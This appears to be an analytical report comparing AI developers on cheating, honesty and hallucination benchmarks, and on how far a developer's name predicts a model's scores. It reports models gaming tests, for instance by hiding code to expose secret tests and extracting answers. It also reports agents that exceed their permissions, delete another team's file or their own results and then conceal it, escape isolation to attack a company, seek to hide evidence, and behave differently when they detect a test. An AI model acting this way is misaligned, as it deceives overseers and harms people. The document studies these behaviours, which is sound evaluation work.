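METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, tested GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before its release. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with its ReAct harness, the software that lets a model carry out a task step by step. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

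GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR couldn't reliably measure its time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

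| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Its summary gives no cheating rate, so readers can't tell from it how much more GPT-5.6 Sol cheated than the next-worst model. METR also warned that the instructions given to a model, and even the exact wording of a task, can change how often the model cheats. In the British study, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked between OpenAI's two other models, and chance could explain its difference from either. Both testers found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than the Claude models they had tested, but their results don't show that it cheated more than earlier GPT models.

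OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement to get access to the model. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change the post's conclusions. The arrangement gives little reason to doubt a finding that embarrassed OpenAI, but it would be a bigger concern if METR had reported that the model hardly cheated.

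### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) gives the reasons of Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, but no test scores. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing hard tasks without help, but it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

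Both faults are closely related to cheating. An agent that exceeds its permissions to finish a job, then gives a false account of it, has done most of what the British monitor was looking for. OpenAI's own tests thus showed that its models had become worse on this kind of behaviour within a single generation, only weeks after a release the company had presented as a large improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the report, and now holds first place in Gray Swan's test.

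A public ranking may never include a withheld model, which creates a selection effect. Suppose one developer trains four models that cheat in 1%, 2%, 10% and 15% of runs, and releases only the first two. A rival trains four models that each cheat in 4% of runs, and releases them all. The first developer ranks ahead because its public models average 1.5%, although all four of its models average 7%. Its public record would also hide how much its models vary from one to the next.

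How much this matters depends on who is using the ranking. A strict release check is a safety advantage for a hospital, which will never run a model that the developer has held back, and that advantage may well carry over to the next model. But the ranking would mislead a regulator who wants to know whether a company can reliably train models that don't cheat, or anyone worried about models that staff use inside the company before release. The advantage also lasts only as long as the company keeps applying the check, including when a competitor has just released something better.

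A model that behaves well in the developer's tests but badly elsewhere will pass the check. A developer that picks the best scorer from several candidates will also sometimes pick one that scored well by chance. Zeff describes OpenAI's decision as rare, but other developers may have quietly held back models too. If so, their public records are just as selective, and outsiders cannot correct for it.

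### Gray Swan's test of ordinary tasks

Gray Swan published its cheating benchmark in December 2026 as part of its public tracker. The benchmark measures how often agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step jobs, cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that it has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

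For each scenario, Gray Swan takes the share of runs in which the agent cheated, then averages the 25 shares. It has scored 20 models. These are the results for four developers' flagships:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |

OpenAI's models took the first four of the 20 places, including GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 tied for fifth, and another OpenAI or Anthropic model came seventh. Google's smaller models cheated more than Gemini 4 Neon, and one cheated more than Grok.

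The gap between xAI and the rest is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is much less certain. Each of the 25 scenarios counts equally, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. Cheating in a single scenario could therefore explain the whole gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 has the same score, which suggests a similar interval, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would be just below it.

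Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### Did OpenAI improve, or did the tasks change?

The two developers swapped places between July and December. They make only one pair, so by the measures used for the other rankings, zero pairs out of one kept their order. This would happen half the time if the order were random. The details of the tests are more informative than this count.

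OpenAI's flagship cheated in 12.6% of runs in the British study, and its successor cheated in 0.8% of runs in Gray Swan's, about a sixteenth as often. The Claude models' rates fell by about half, from 7.8% and 9.1% to 4.1%. If the only difference were that Gray Swan's tasks offered fewer temptations to cheat, both companies' rates should have fallen by a similar proportion. Either OpenAI's models got better, or hacking tasks make GPT models in particular more likely to cheat.

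Several pieces of evidence suggest that OpenAI improved. In July 2026, about 1,200 of its agents broke out of isolation during a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They posted more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, including part of the training for Astra, while it improved the isolation of its systems and strengthened its alignment training. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it also began to require that models pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them. The attack gave OpenAI a reason to improve, and these measures are a plausible means. In its own test of whether models exceed their permitted targets, OpenAI reported a fall from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra, as one would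 expect after such changes.

*GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, November 2026), an outside experiment, tested both OpenAI generations. Each model was told that it was a research agent that had just proved something important, such as a fast way to break common encryption, and that it had to report to an organisation whose reports often leaked to the military. GPT-5.6 deleted the dangerous result and kept quiet about it in 57% of episodes. Astra, like Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted the result and always said so when it did.

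GPT-5.6 deleted work without permission and hid that it had done so. This isn't quite cheating, since the model gained nothing by it and may have been trying to prevent harm. The next generation mostly stopped doing this. Kezin and colleagues found that OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic on this behaviour, a smaller improvement than Gray Swan's ranking implies.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a test from before the summer, gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or working out the answer from data stored near the task. These tasks were much closer to ordinary office and programming work than to hacking. A Claude model did best, with no cheating. Anthropic therefore had a model at the top on ordinary tasks too before OpenAI changed its training, which makes it less likely that the type of task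 alone explains the reversal.

The evidence for the other explanation is that the two companies ranked differently on different tests within a single summer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the same British institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in other hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities online and to slip malicious code into a public software project. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of them, and most of the rest came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which reverses the order in the July study.

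Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) explains that the conditions were different. The researchers deliberately connected the models to the internet, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and didn't tell the models to stay offline. They were also unsure when a model understood that its actions were real. The nineteen actions can't be turned into a rate without a count of runs, and Mythos 5 is newer than the Mythos Preview in the July study. Even so, a buyer who had read only this second result in August would have formed the opposite view of the two companies.

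Task difficulty may also affect the order. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when the easier routes are closed. A very hard hacking task leaves a model stuck far more often than a request to tidy up storage. Two models that behave equally well on tasks they can do could still behave very differently when they are stuck.

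Hacking tasks also require a model to break into some systems and leave others alone, so the British institute may have counted some misreadings of the rules as cheating. Its researchers acknowledged this possibility in cases where models described their own forbidden actions as permitted. A developer could reduce such mistakes by training its models to read limits more carefully, but this might do little to make their ordinary work more honest.

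Another possibility is that newer models cheat about as much but testers catch them less. Before any of the GPT-6 models came out, METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI had told it that the model had once tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A fall from record levels of cheating to 0.8% in five months is the sort of result METR had in mind. Nothing published so far shows that GPT-6.2 Astra hides its cheating, and some forms of cheating, such as deleting another team's file, are hard to hide from a tester who can inspect the system afterwards.

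*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can detect whether a model has used one. The result therefore doesn't depend on a monitor's interpretation of the model's reasoning, but the test covers only the shortcuts its designers thought of.

OpenAI probably improved between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, since its training changed and two tests that included both generations show a large difference. It is much less clear whether it also passed Anthropic. OpenAI's lead in Gray Swan's test is small enough to come from one scenario, and a single new model can erase a lead that size. On the same test, Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, a drop three times as large as the present gap between the two companies' flagships.

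Results for the same model on both tests would help distinguish between the explanations, but none of the models named in Gray Swan's summary or in Faisal's report is among the five in the British study. The most useful missing result is GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate on Gray Swan's 25 scenarios. A rate of about 1% would mean that the difference in tasks explains most of the reversal, while a rate above 10% would mean that OpenAI's models had changed and that the July ranking was out of date before the end of the year.

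## Honesty scores across successive models

An agent that cheats on a task often also gives its user a false account of the result. Models can mislead people even when there is no task to cheat on, and a tester then has to tell a lie from a mistake. Suppose a model answers a neutral question by saying that the San Diego Zoo has no living woolly mammoths, but when told to write as the zoo's publicist, it assures a visitor that the mammoths are on show every day. The contradiction points to a lie, because a model that was simply wrong would also have misled the visitor but would have given the same wrong answer both times.

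Accuracy is whether a model's statements are true, and honesty is whether they match what it believes. A hospital can often improve a model's accuracy by giving it the right documents, but more documents won't help if the model already has a patient's record and misreports it to please a manager.

Two honesty tests have results for several generations of models. On MASK, which measures lying under pressure, Anthropic stayed first among six developers through 2025, while those in the middle of the ranking changed places. On Omniscience, which measures how often models make up answers, every pair among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI swapped places at least once within about a year.

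### How MASK detects a lie

The Center for AI Safety built MASK with Scale AI, a company that prepares data and tests for AI developers. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, describe 1,500 examples, 500 of which they keep private. Each example concerns a fact that the researchers can check, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers establish what the model holds to be true. They ask about the fact in neutral terms three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter.
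2. They put the model under pressure with a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. Some prompts ask for the falsehood outright, but most only describe a situation in which it would be convenient.
3. Another language model works out which version of the fact each answer supports, and software compares the two. If the answer under pressure contradicts the neutral one, the model has lied.

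"Belief" here means only that a model answers consistently when nobody is pressuring it. Ren and colleagues leave open whether models believe things the way people do.

The honesty score is 100% minus the share of examples in which the model lied, so evasive answers and examples in which the model has no belief count in its favour. According to Scale AI's *MASK*, these make up about 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model. A developer could therefore improve its score by training models to dodge awkward questions. In the original study, no model gave a plainly honest answer in more than 46% of cases.

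The automatic marking adds some noise to the scores. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic verdicts matched theirs 86.4% of the time. A gap of two or three points between developers is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in honesty.

### Results in early 2025

These were the lie rates of ten prominent models when the paper came out in March 2025. Developers have since replaced all ten models.

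| Developer | Models | Lie rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.6%, 33.4% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek | R1, V3 | 42.9%, 53.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 Preview, GPT-4o, o3-mini | 43.5%, 44.5%, 48.6% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% |
| xAI | Grok 2 | 63.0% |

Models trained with more computing power tended to score higher on accuracy but lower on honesty. Across 27 models from five families, the rank correlation with training computing power was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because a small model with few settled beliefs has fewer chances to contradict them. Even so, the results don't suggest that increasing a model's size is enough to make it honest.

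Ren and colleagues infer that high honesty scores come from design decisions and fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. A developer can carry these over to its next model or change them.

### The order from one release to the next

Scale AI's public leaderboard uses only the 500 private examples. It covers an earlier and a later model from each of six developers, released between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The figures after ± give the 95% confidence interval.

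| Developer | Earlier model | Honesty score | Later model | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 72.3 ± 2.5 | Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 87.9 ± 3.8 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 61.4 ± 2.0 | Llama 4 Maverick | 49.7 ± 1.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (November 2024) | 60.1 ± 2.1 | GPT-4.5 Preview | 56.9 ± 4.0 |
| DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025) | 57.3 ± 2.6 | R1-0528 | 53.0 ± 4.2 |
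| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 48.7 ± 2.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 55.9 ± 3.5 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411 | 47.5 ± 1.7 | Mistral Medium 3 | 42.6 ± 3.3 |

Eleven of the 15 pairs of developers kept their order (73%), and rho was 0.6. If the second ranking were random, at least 11 pairs would keep their order about 14% of the time. Anthropic was first and Mistral last in both rounds. Among the other four developers, only two of six pairs kept their order, mainly because Meta fell from second to fifth.

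Most of the reversals involved scores too close to tell apart. Scale AI treats one model as better than another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. By that rule, nine pairs of developers were clearly apart in both rounds, and eight kept their order. In the ninth, Google started well behind Meta and finished ahead.

Meta's early rank may have been partly due to luck in the choice of questions. Llama 3.1 405B lied in 28.0% of the full set of examples but in 38.6% of the private ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was about 27% on both. Llama lied less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the full set, but its rate was 11 percentage points higher on the private set.

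Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3 in its ordinary mode and 82.1 when it reasoned before answering. The table compares an ordinary Anthropic model with a later one that reasons first, so it exaggerates the company's gain between generations. Anthropic would have led in either mode.

Scale AI also reports that the people who wrote the pressure prompts worked against a fixed list of 2024 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Prompts written to make a developer's old model fail could make its next one look better. Anthropic and Google rose, but OpenAI and Meta fell, so this effect can't explain the whole pattern.

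### Few comparable scores for later models

The leaderboard has not kept up with model releases. The October 2026 version of Scale Labs' *MASK* has only six more results than the September 2025 version. Four of the new scores are above 85 and two are below 50, so models still differ widely in how readily they lie.

The Center for AI Safety runs a public dashboard that tests every model in the same way. When it opened in November 2025, its Risk Index averaged six tests, including MASK and tests of resistance to jailbreaks and overconfidence on hard academic questions. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 33.6 on a scale where lower is safer, and that Gemini 3 Pro came ninth. This fits Anthropic's earlier lead on MASK, but an average of six tests can't show which developer's model was most honest.

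According to the same newsletter, Anthropic's own audit found that Opus 4.5 tended to notice when someone was testing it and tended towards dishonesty. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with a customer. Ren and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by having people write the prompts and by avoiding stock names such as "John Doe" that make a scenario look artificial.

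Developers' own figures add very little. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists only one MASK result, so it can't be used to rank developers on that test. The result is xAI's self-reported score of 0.510 for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which would mean the model lied in about half the examples. Grok 2 lied in 63%, but xAI ran the newer test itself, so the two figures don't establish an improvement.

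The evidence of a stable order among developers on lying under pressure ends in 2025, and sycophancy scores can't fill the gap yet either. Gray Swan now has a sycophancy benchmark, on which Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% in November 2026, but we would need results for several generations from each developer to see whether an order lasts.

### Omniscience and made-up answers

MASK shows little about whether a model admits it doesn't know something, because it excludes facts on which the model has no settled belief. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has tested this since November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and software. The model can't search for answers and is told that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. A second model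 marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The test produces three figures. If a model answers c questions correctly and i incorrectly out of N, then:

- accuracy = c / N
- hallucination rate = i / (N − c)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of giving a partial one or admitting that it didn't know. A wrong answer isn't necessarily a lie, since the model may believe it. The rate measures how well a model recognises and admits the limits of its knowledge, which is a different part of honesty from the one MASK tests.

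| Developer | At launch, November 2025 | Later models, same questions | Revised questions, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus, 48% | Claude Fable 5.1, about 73% | Claude Fable 5.2, about 57% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, between 48% and 64% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 92%; GPT-6 Astra, 51% | – |
| xAI | Grok 4, 64% | Grok 4.20, 17% | – |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, over 78% | Gemini 3 Pro, about 85% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

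The rates marked "about" are calculated from a model's accuracy and net score, which differ by the share of questions it got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 in September 2026. The model therefore got 24% of the questions wrong, which is 73% of the 33% it didn't get right. Rounding could move this rate by about four points.

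GPT-5.1's range follows from the launch results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). GPT-5.1 had a higher net score than Grok 4 despite lower accuracy, so it must have made up fewer answers. Three Claude models had the lowest rates of made-up answers, the highest being 48%, so GPT-5.1's rate must be above that.

At launch, the order from lowest rate to highest was Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed xAI's Grok 4.20 with the lowest rate of any model. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a lower rate than Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* then listed Google's Gemini 4 in first place. Within about a year, the order of each of the six pairs of developers had reversed at some point.

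The order of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reversed completely between the start and end of the period. This would happen one time in six if the final order were random, so it doesn't prove that past rank is useless to buyers, but it doesn't support relying on it either.

The October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The last column is therefore hard to compare with the others. But the revision doesn't explain the reversals, because OpenAI passed Anthropic on the original questions, and Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2 were both tested on the revised set.

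Some changes within a single company were larger than any gap between companies at launch. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose by four points, so the improvement didn't come from the model declining questions it could have answered. Google's rate fell from about 85% with Gemini 3 Pro to 4% with Gemini 4.

In March 2026, the Artificial Analysis leaderboard showed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, which had scored 48% at launch. By April, a rate of 17% was enough for first place, so the 0% was probably a data error.

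### Leading on one measure and trailing on another

Anthropic's rank has been steadier on the net score than on hallucination rate. Claude 4.1 Opus came first at the benchmark's launch with 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro then overtook it with 13, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 44 to 43, and Fable 5.2 now leads with 67. Anthropic was first or second among developers each time, even though its hallucination rate went from the best of the four to well behind Google's.

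Both results are possible because a model can earn a high net score by answering many questions correctly. Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly. It didn't often decline to answer, but there were few questions it couldn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon can't have answered more than about 65% correctly, or its net score would have been among the top three. It answered at most 4% of all questions incorrectly, because it usually declined to answer when it didn't have the correct answer.

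Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score takes off one point for each wrong answer, but Jackson and colleagues chose that penalty and suggest that a later version could use half a point. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon did answer 65% correctly, and so about 1.4% incorrectly. With a two-point penalty, it would score about 62 and Fable 5.2 would score 55. A hospital might well prefer the heavier penalty, since a doctor can look up a missing fact but may act on a false one.

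The hallucination rate is no better a guide on its own. In September 2026 the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A model that declined every question would be useless but have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also have been zero, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models at launch.

A developer's rank also depends on the subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led overall and in law, but Grok 4 led in health. A hospital choosing by overall rank would have picked a different developer from one choosing by rank in health.

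A more basic reason Omniscience and MASK can disagree is that a model may accurately recognise the limits of its knowledge and still say things it knows are false under pressure. xAI's models may be an example. Grok 4.20 made up fewer answers than any other model in April 2026, while the earlier Grok 4.1 Thinking lied under pressure about half the time, by xAI's own figure. These are different releases, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

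### Why the honesty order may be less stable

On MASK, 73% of pairs of developers kept their order, compared with 80% and 83% in F5's jailbreak tests. With so few developers, that difference amounts to one or two pairs and could easily be chance. The order on hallucination rates has been much less stable than on MASK or the jailbreak tests.

The best-supported explanation is that modest changes can shift honesty a great deal. *The MASK Benchmark*, a summary by the MASK researchers, reports that an instruction to "always be honest" raised honesty by about 12%, and that adjusting the model's internal activity raised it by about 14% in some cases. Several developers in the middle of the 2025 ranking had scores closer together than that, so one of them could have moved up by rewriting its model's standing instructions.

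Developers may also have had a reason to train models to guess. Most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that always attempts an answer scores higher. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes persistent hallucination to this scoring. Their results fit the argument, since GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at launch and had a hallucination rate of 81%. A developer that starts to reward admissions of ignorance could improve sharply in one generation. The falls in hallucination rates at OpenAI and Google fit this explanation, but Artificial Analysis measured only the results, not the training.

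Another possibility is that developers train models more directly to refuse dangerous requests than to be honest. Concordia AI's *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* gives this some indirect support. In its tests, 40% of models scored above 80 on resistance to 31 jailbreak methods, and the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. Only four models scored above 80 on MASK. But the two scales measure different things, so a score of 80 may be harder to reach on one than on the other.

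Filters may also help explain why the jailbreak order is steadier than the honesty order, though this is untested. A developer can reuse a filter for weapons requests with each new model, but a filter for lies would have to compare the model's statements with its beliefs. Testers could check this by repeating the jailbreak tests with the filters switched off. If filters explain the difference, the jailbreak order should then change about as much between generations as the honesty order does.

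## How much of a model's score comes from its developer

The rankings so far compare one leading model per company at each date. But most companies sell several models at once, and a hospital on a tight budget may buy a small or older one. The hospital can infer a lot about that model from the developer's name if the developer's models all score alike, but much less if their scores are far apart, even if the developer's leading model always ranks first.

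A steady rank may also have little to do with how the developer works. A developer's models could score well because they are more capable, because outsiders can't download them, or because filters catch dangerous requests before the model answers. A rival could copy any of these advantages, and the developer could lose them.

### The spread among one company's models

Google's models cover most of the range of scores on Gray Swan's cheating test, so knowing only that Google made a model is little help in predicting how often it will cheat. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The 54.8-point gap between Google's best and worst models is wider than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7. OpenAI's two newest models were much closer together, at 0.8% and 1.1%.

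On F5 Labs' top-ten list for August 2026, four Anthropic models scored close together in jailbreak testing, between 94.7 and 98.0, and three OpenAI models scored between 90.6 and 92.4. The list leaves out lower-scoring models, so it makes companies look more consistent than they are. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna joined the test that month but wasn't on the list, so it must have scored below the cutoff of 89.8. In F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), two xAI models outside the top ten, Grok 4.5 and the older Grok 4.3, scored 25 points apart.

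Companies also differ in how consistent their models are. In Bosnjakovic's study of 18 models, the three Claude models came from three generations and three price levels, yet their scores on false balance (treating a weak case as equal to a strong one) differed by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. Meta's three models differed by 0.89. Most of that gap came from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did better than every Claude model. Without the small model, Meta would have moved from last of five developers to third on this trait. Bosnjakovic kept the small model in the study because companies that standardise on open models use small ones to save money.

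### Splitting the variation in two

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in models' scores that is between developers rather than among models from the same developer. A share of 100% would mean that all models from the same developer score the same, and 0% would mean that knowing the developer doesn't help predict a model's score. The share is also the expected correlation between the scores of two models picked at random from the same developer.

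A ranking by EuroSafeAI, a research group hosted by the University of Toronto, suits this calculation because it covers several models from each of five developers. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) gives each model an overall safety score out of 100, the average of three components. The group calls the scores preliminary. These are the fifteen highest of the 17:

| Developer | Scores | Average | Squared distances from the average, added up |
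|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 81, 79 | 80.0 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 76, 75, 74, 71 | 74.0 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek | 73, 71, 70 | 71.3 | 4.7 |
| Google | 73, 73, 71, 67 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| xAI | 71, 66 | 68.5 | 12.5 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the variance within developers. The last column adds up to 57.2. Dividing by 10, the number of models minus the number of developers, gives 5.7.
2. Find the variance between developers. Take each developer's distance from the overall average of 72.7, square it, multiply by its number of models and add up the results, which gives 165.8. Dividing by 4, the number of developers minus one, gives 41.4. Some of this is luck, because an average of two or three models would differ from the next developer's even if the name meant nothing. Subtracting 5.7 and dividing by 2.93, roughly the number of models per developer, leaves 12.2.
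3. Divide the between-developer variance by the total. 12.2 / (12.2 + 5.7) is 68%.

About two thirds of the variation in scores lies between developers, but this estimate comes from only five developers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from under 20% to over 95%. Without Anthropic's two models, the share falls to 30%, and chance could explain differences that small among the other four developers. The sixteenth model in the ranking, another DeepSeek model, scored 66 at most, so including it would lower the overall share to about 64% or less.

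Gray Swan's summary and the report by Faisal give individual cheating scores for ten of the 20 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The same calculation gives a between-developer share of 40% for these ten, but leaving out one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raises it to 90%, because the scores of Google's other models are much closer together. Both figures are uncertain because xAI has only one model in the set and press reports tend to pick out extreme scores.

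Bosnjakovic's results allow a third estimate. On most traits, the developers' average scores were spread about as widely as the scores of a typical developer's models. With three models per developer, this implies a between-developer share of about 40%. Among the reported traits, the implied share ranges from about 27% for false balance to about 80% for moral sycophancy.

### What a share of 40% is worth to a buyer

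Suppose developers account for 40% of the variation in models' scores, and a hospital has seen test results for only one of a developer's models, which scored 10 points above average. The best guess for another of that developer's models is 4 points above average, because the other 6 points are probably specific to the tested model. If three of the developer's models had averaged 10 points above, the best guess would rise to 6.7, because several results are better evidence about the developer than one.

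The between-developer share, r, can also be converted into the measure used for the rankings, which is the share of pairs that keep their order. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the expected value of that measure is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

| Share of variation between developers | Expected pairs that keep their order |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 40% | 63% |
| 68% | 74% |
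| 90% | 86% |

Flagship models kept their order somewhat more often than we would expect if the developer accounted for 40% of a model's score. The order held for 73% of pairs on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure, and for 80% to 83% on F5's jailbreak test. This makes sense because these comparisons match one leading model with the next, while two models picked at random from a developer may differ greatly in size and age. The developer's name is therefore a little more reliable as a guide to flagships than to cheap models.

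### Studies that looked for a developer effect directly

Bosnjakovic also compared pairs of developers on all 18 traits, including four with no right answer, such as attitudes to economic inequality. Of 230 comparisons, 79 (34%) showed a meaningful difference, defined here as one that was statistically significant and at least a fifth of a standard deviation. On overconfidence, the five developers with complete results all scored within 0.13 points of one another.

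Bosnjakovic's significance tests treat answers from the same model as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Bosnjakovic admits this and says the results don't extend to models outside the study. The results describe what each company was selling in the first half of 2026, so they can't by themselves predict how its next release will score.

A second study, Parikh's *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), separates the effect of the developer from that of the generation. It tested 38 models in short scenes in which a user applies social pressure. One user insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and turns contemptuous, and another begs for a backdated doctor's note. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025.

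Parikh then recorded how each model held firm or gave in, using 17 categories. Six of these varied by developer in ways release date didn't explain. Anthropic's models more often named the user's feeling, warned of the consequences and offered an alternative. Google's models cited their own nature or rules at three times the average rate, and OpenAI's almost never did. Citing one's own nature or rules is the least reliable category behind these findings, because the automatic coding agreed only moderately with a human reader (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement).

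In these scenes, the developer mostly predicted a model's manner, while the model's release date predicted whether it gave in, which matters much more to the hospital. A buyer choosing between an old model from a respected company and a new one from a middling company may do better with the new one, at least on this kind of behaviour.

Parikh's test of leading questions supports the same conclusion. Parikh asked models for a view on a harmless choice, such as a name for a cat, first neutrally and then with "right?" at the end. The earliest GPT model in the study agreed 4 percentage points more often with the leading version than with the neutral one, while the latest agreed 28 points less often. Claude models went from 7 points more to 32 less, and Alibaba's Qwen models from 16 more to 11 less. If every developer improves over the same period, one that releases a month later than its rivals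 can look better for that reason alone. Parikh warns that size and training methods change along with release date, so date may not be the cause. More resistance is also not always better, since a model that disagrees because the user sounds sure is still reacting to tone.

### Do different tests agree?

A developer's rank can also change because the test has changed. Comparing tests from roughly the same date shows how large this effect could be. The table ranks the four developers that appear in all of these tests.

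| Test | Date | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| HELM AIR (refusing harmful requests) | November 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI |
| Fifteen-model safety scores used above, flagships only | 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI |
| AI Safety Index (company practices) | July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI |
| Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | July 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI level, then Google, xAI |
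| CASI (jailbreaks) | August 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI |
| Cheating on ordinary tasks | December 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI |

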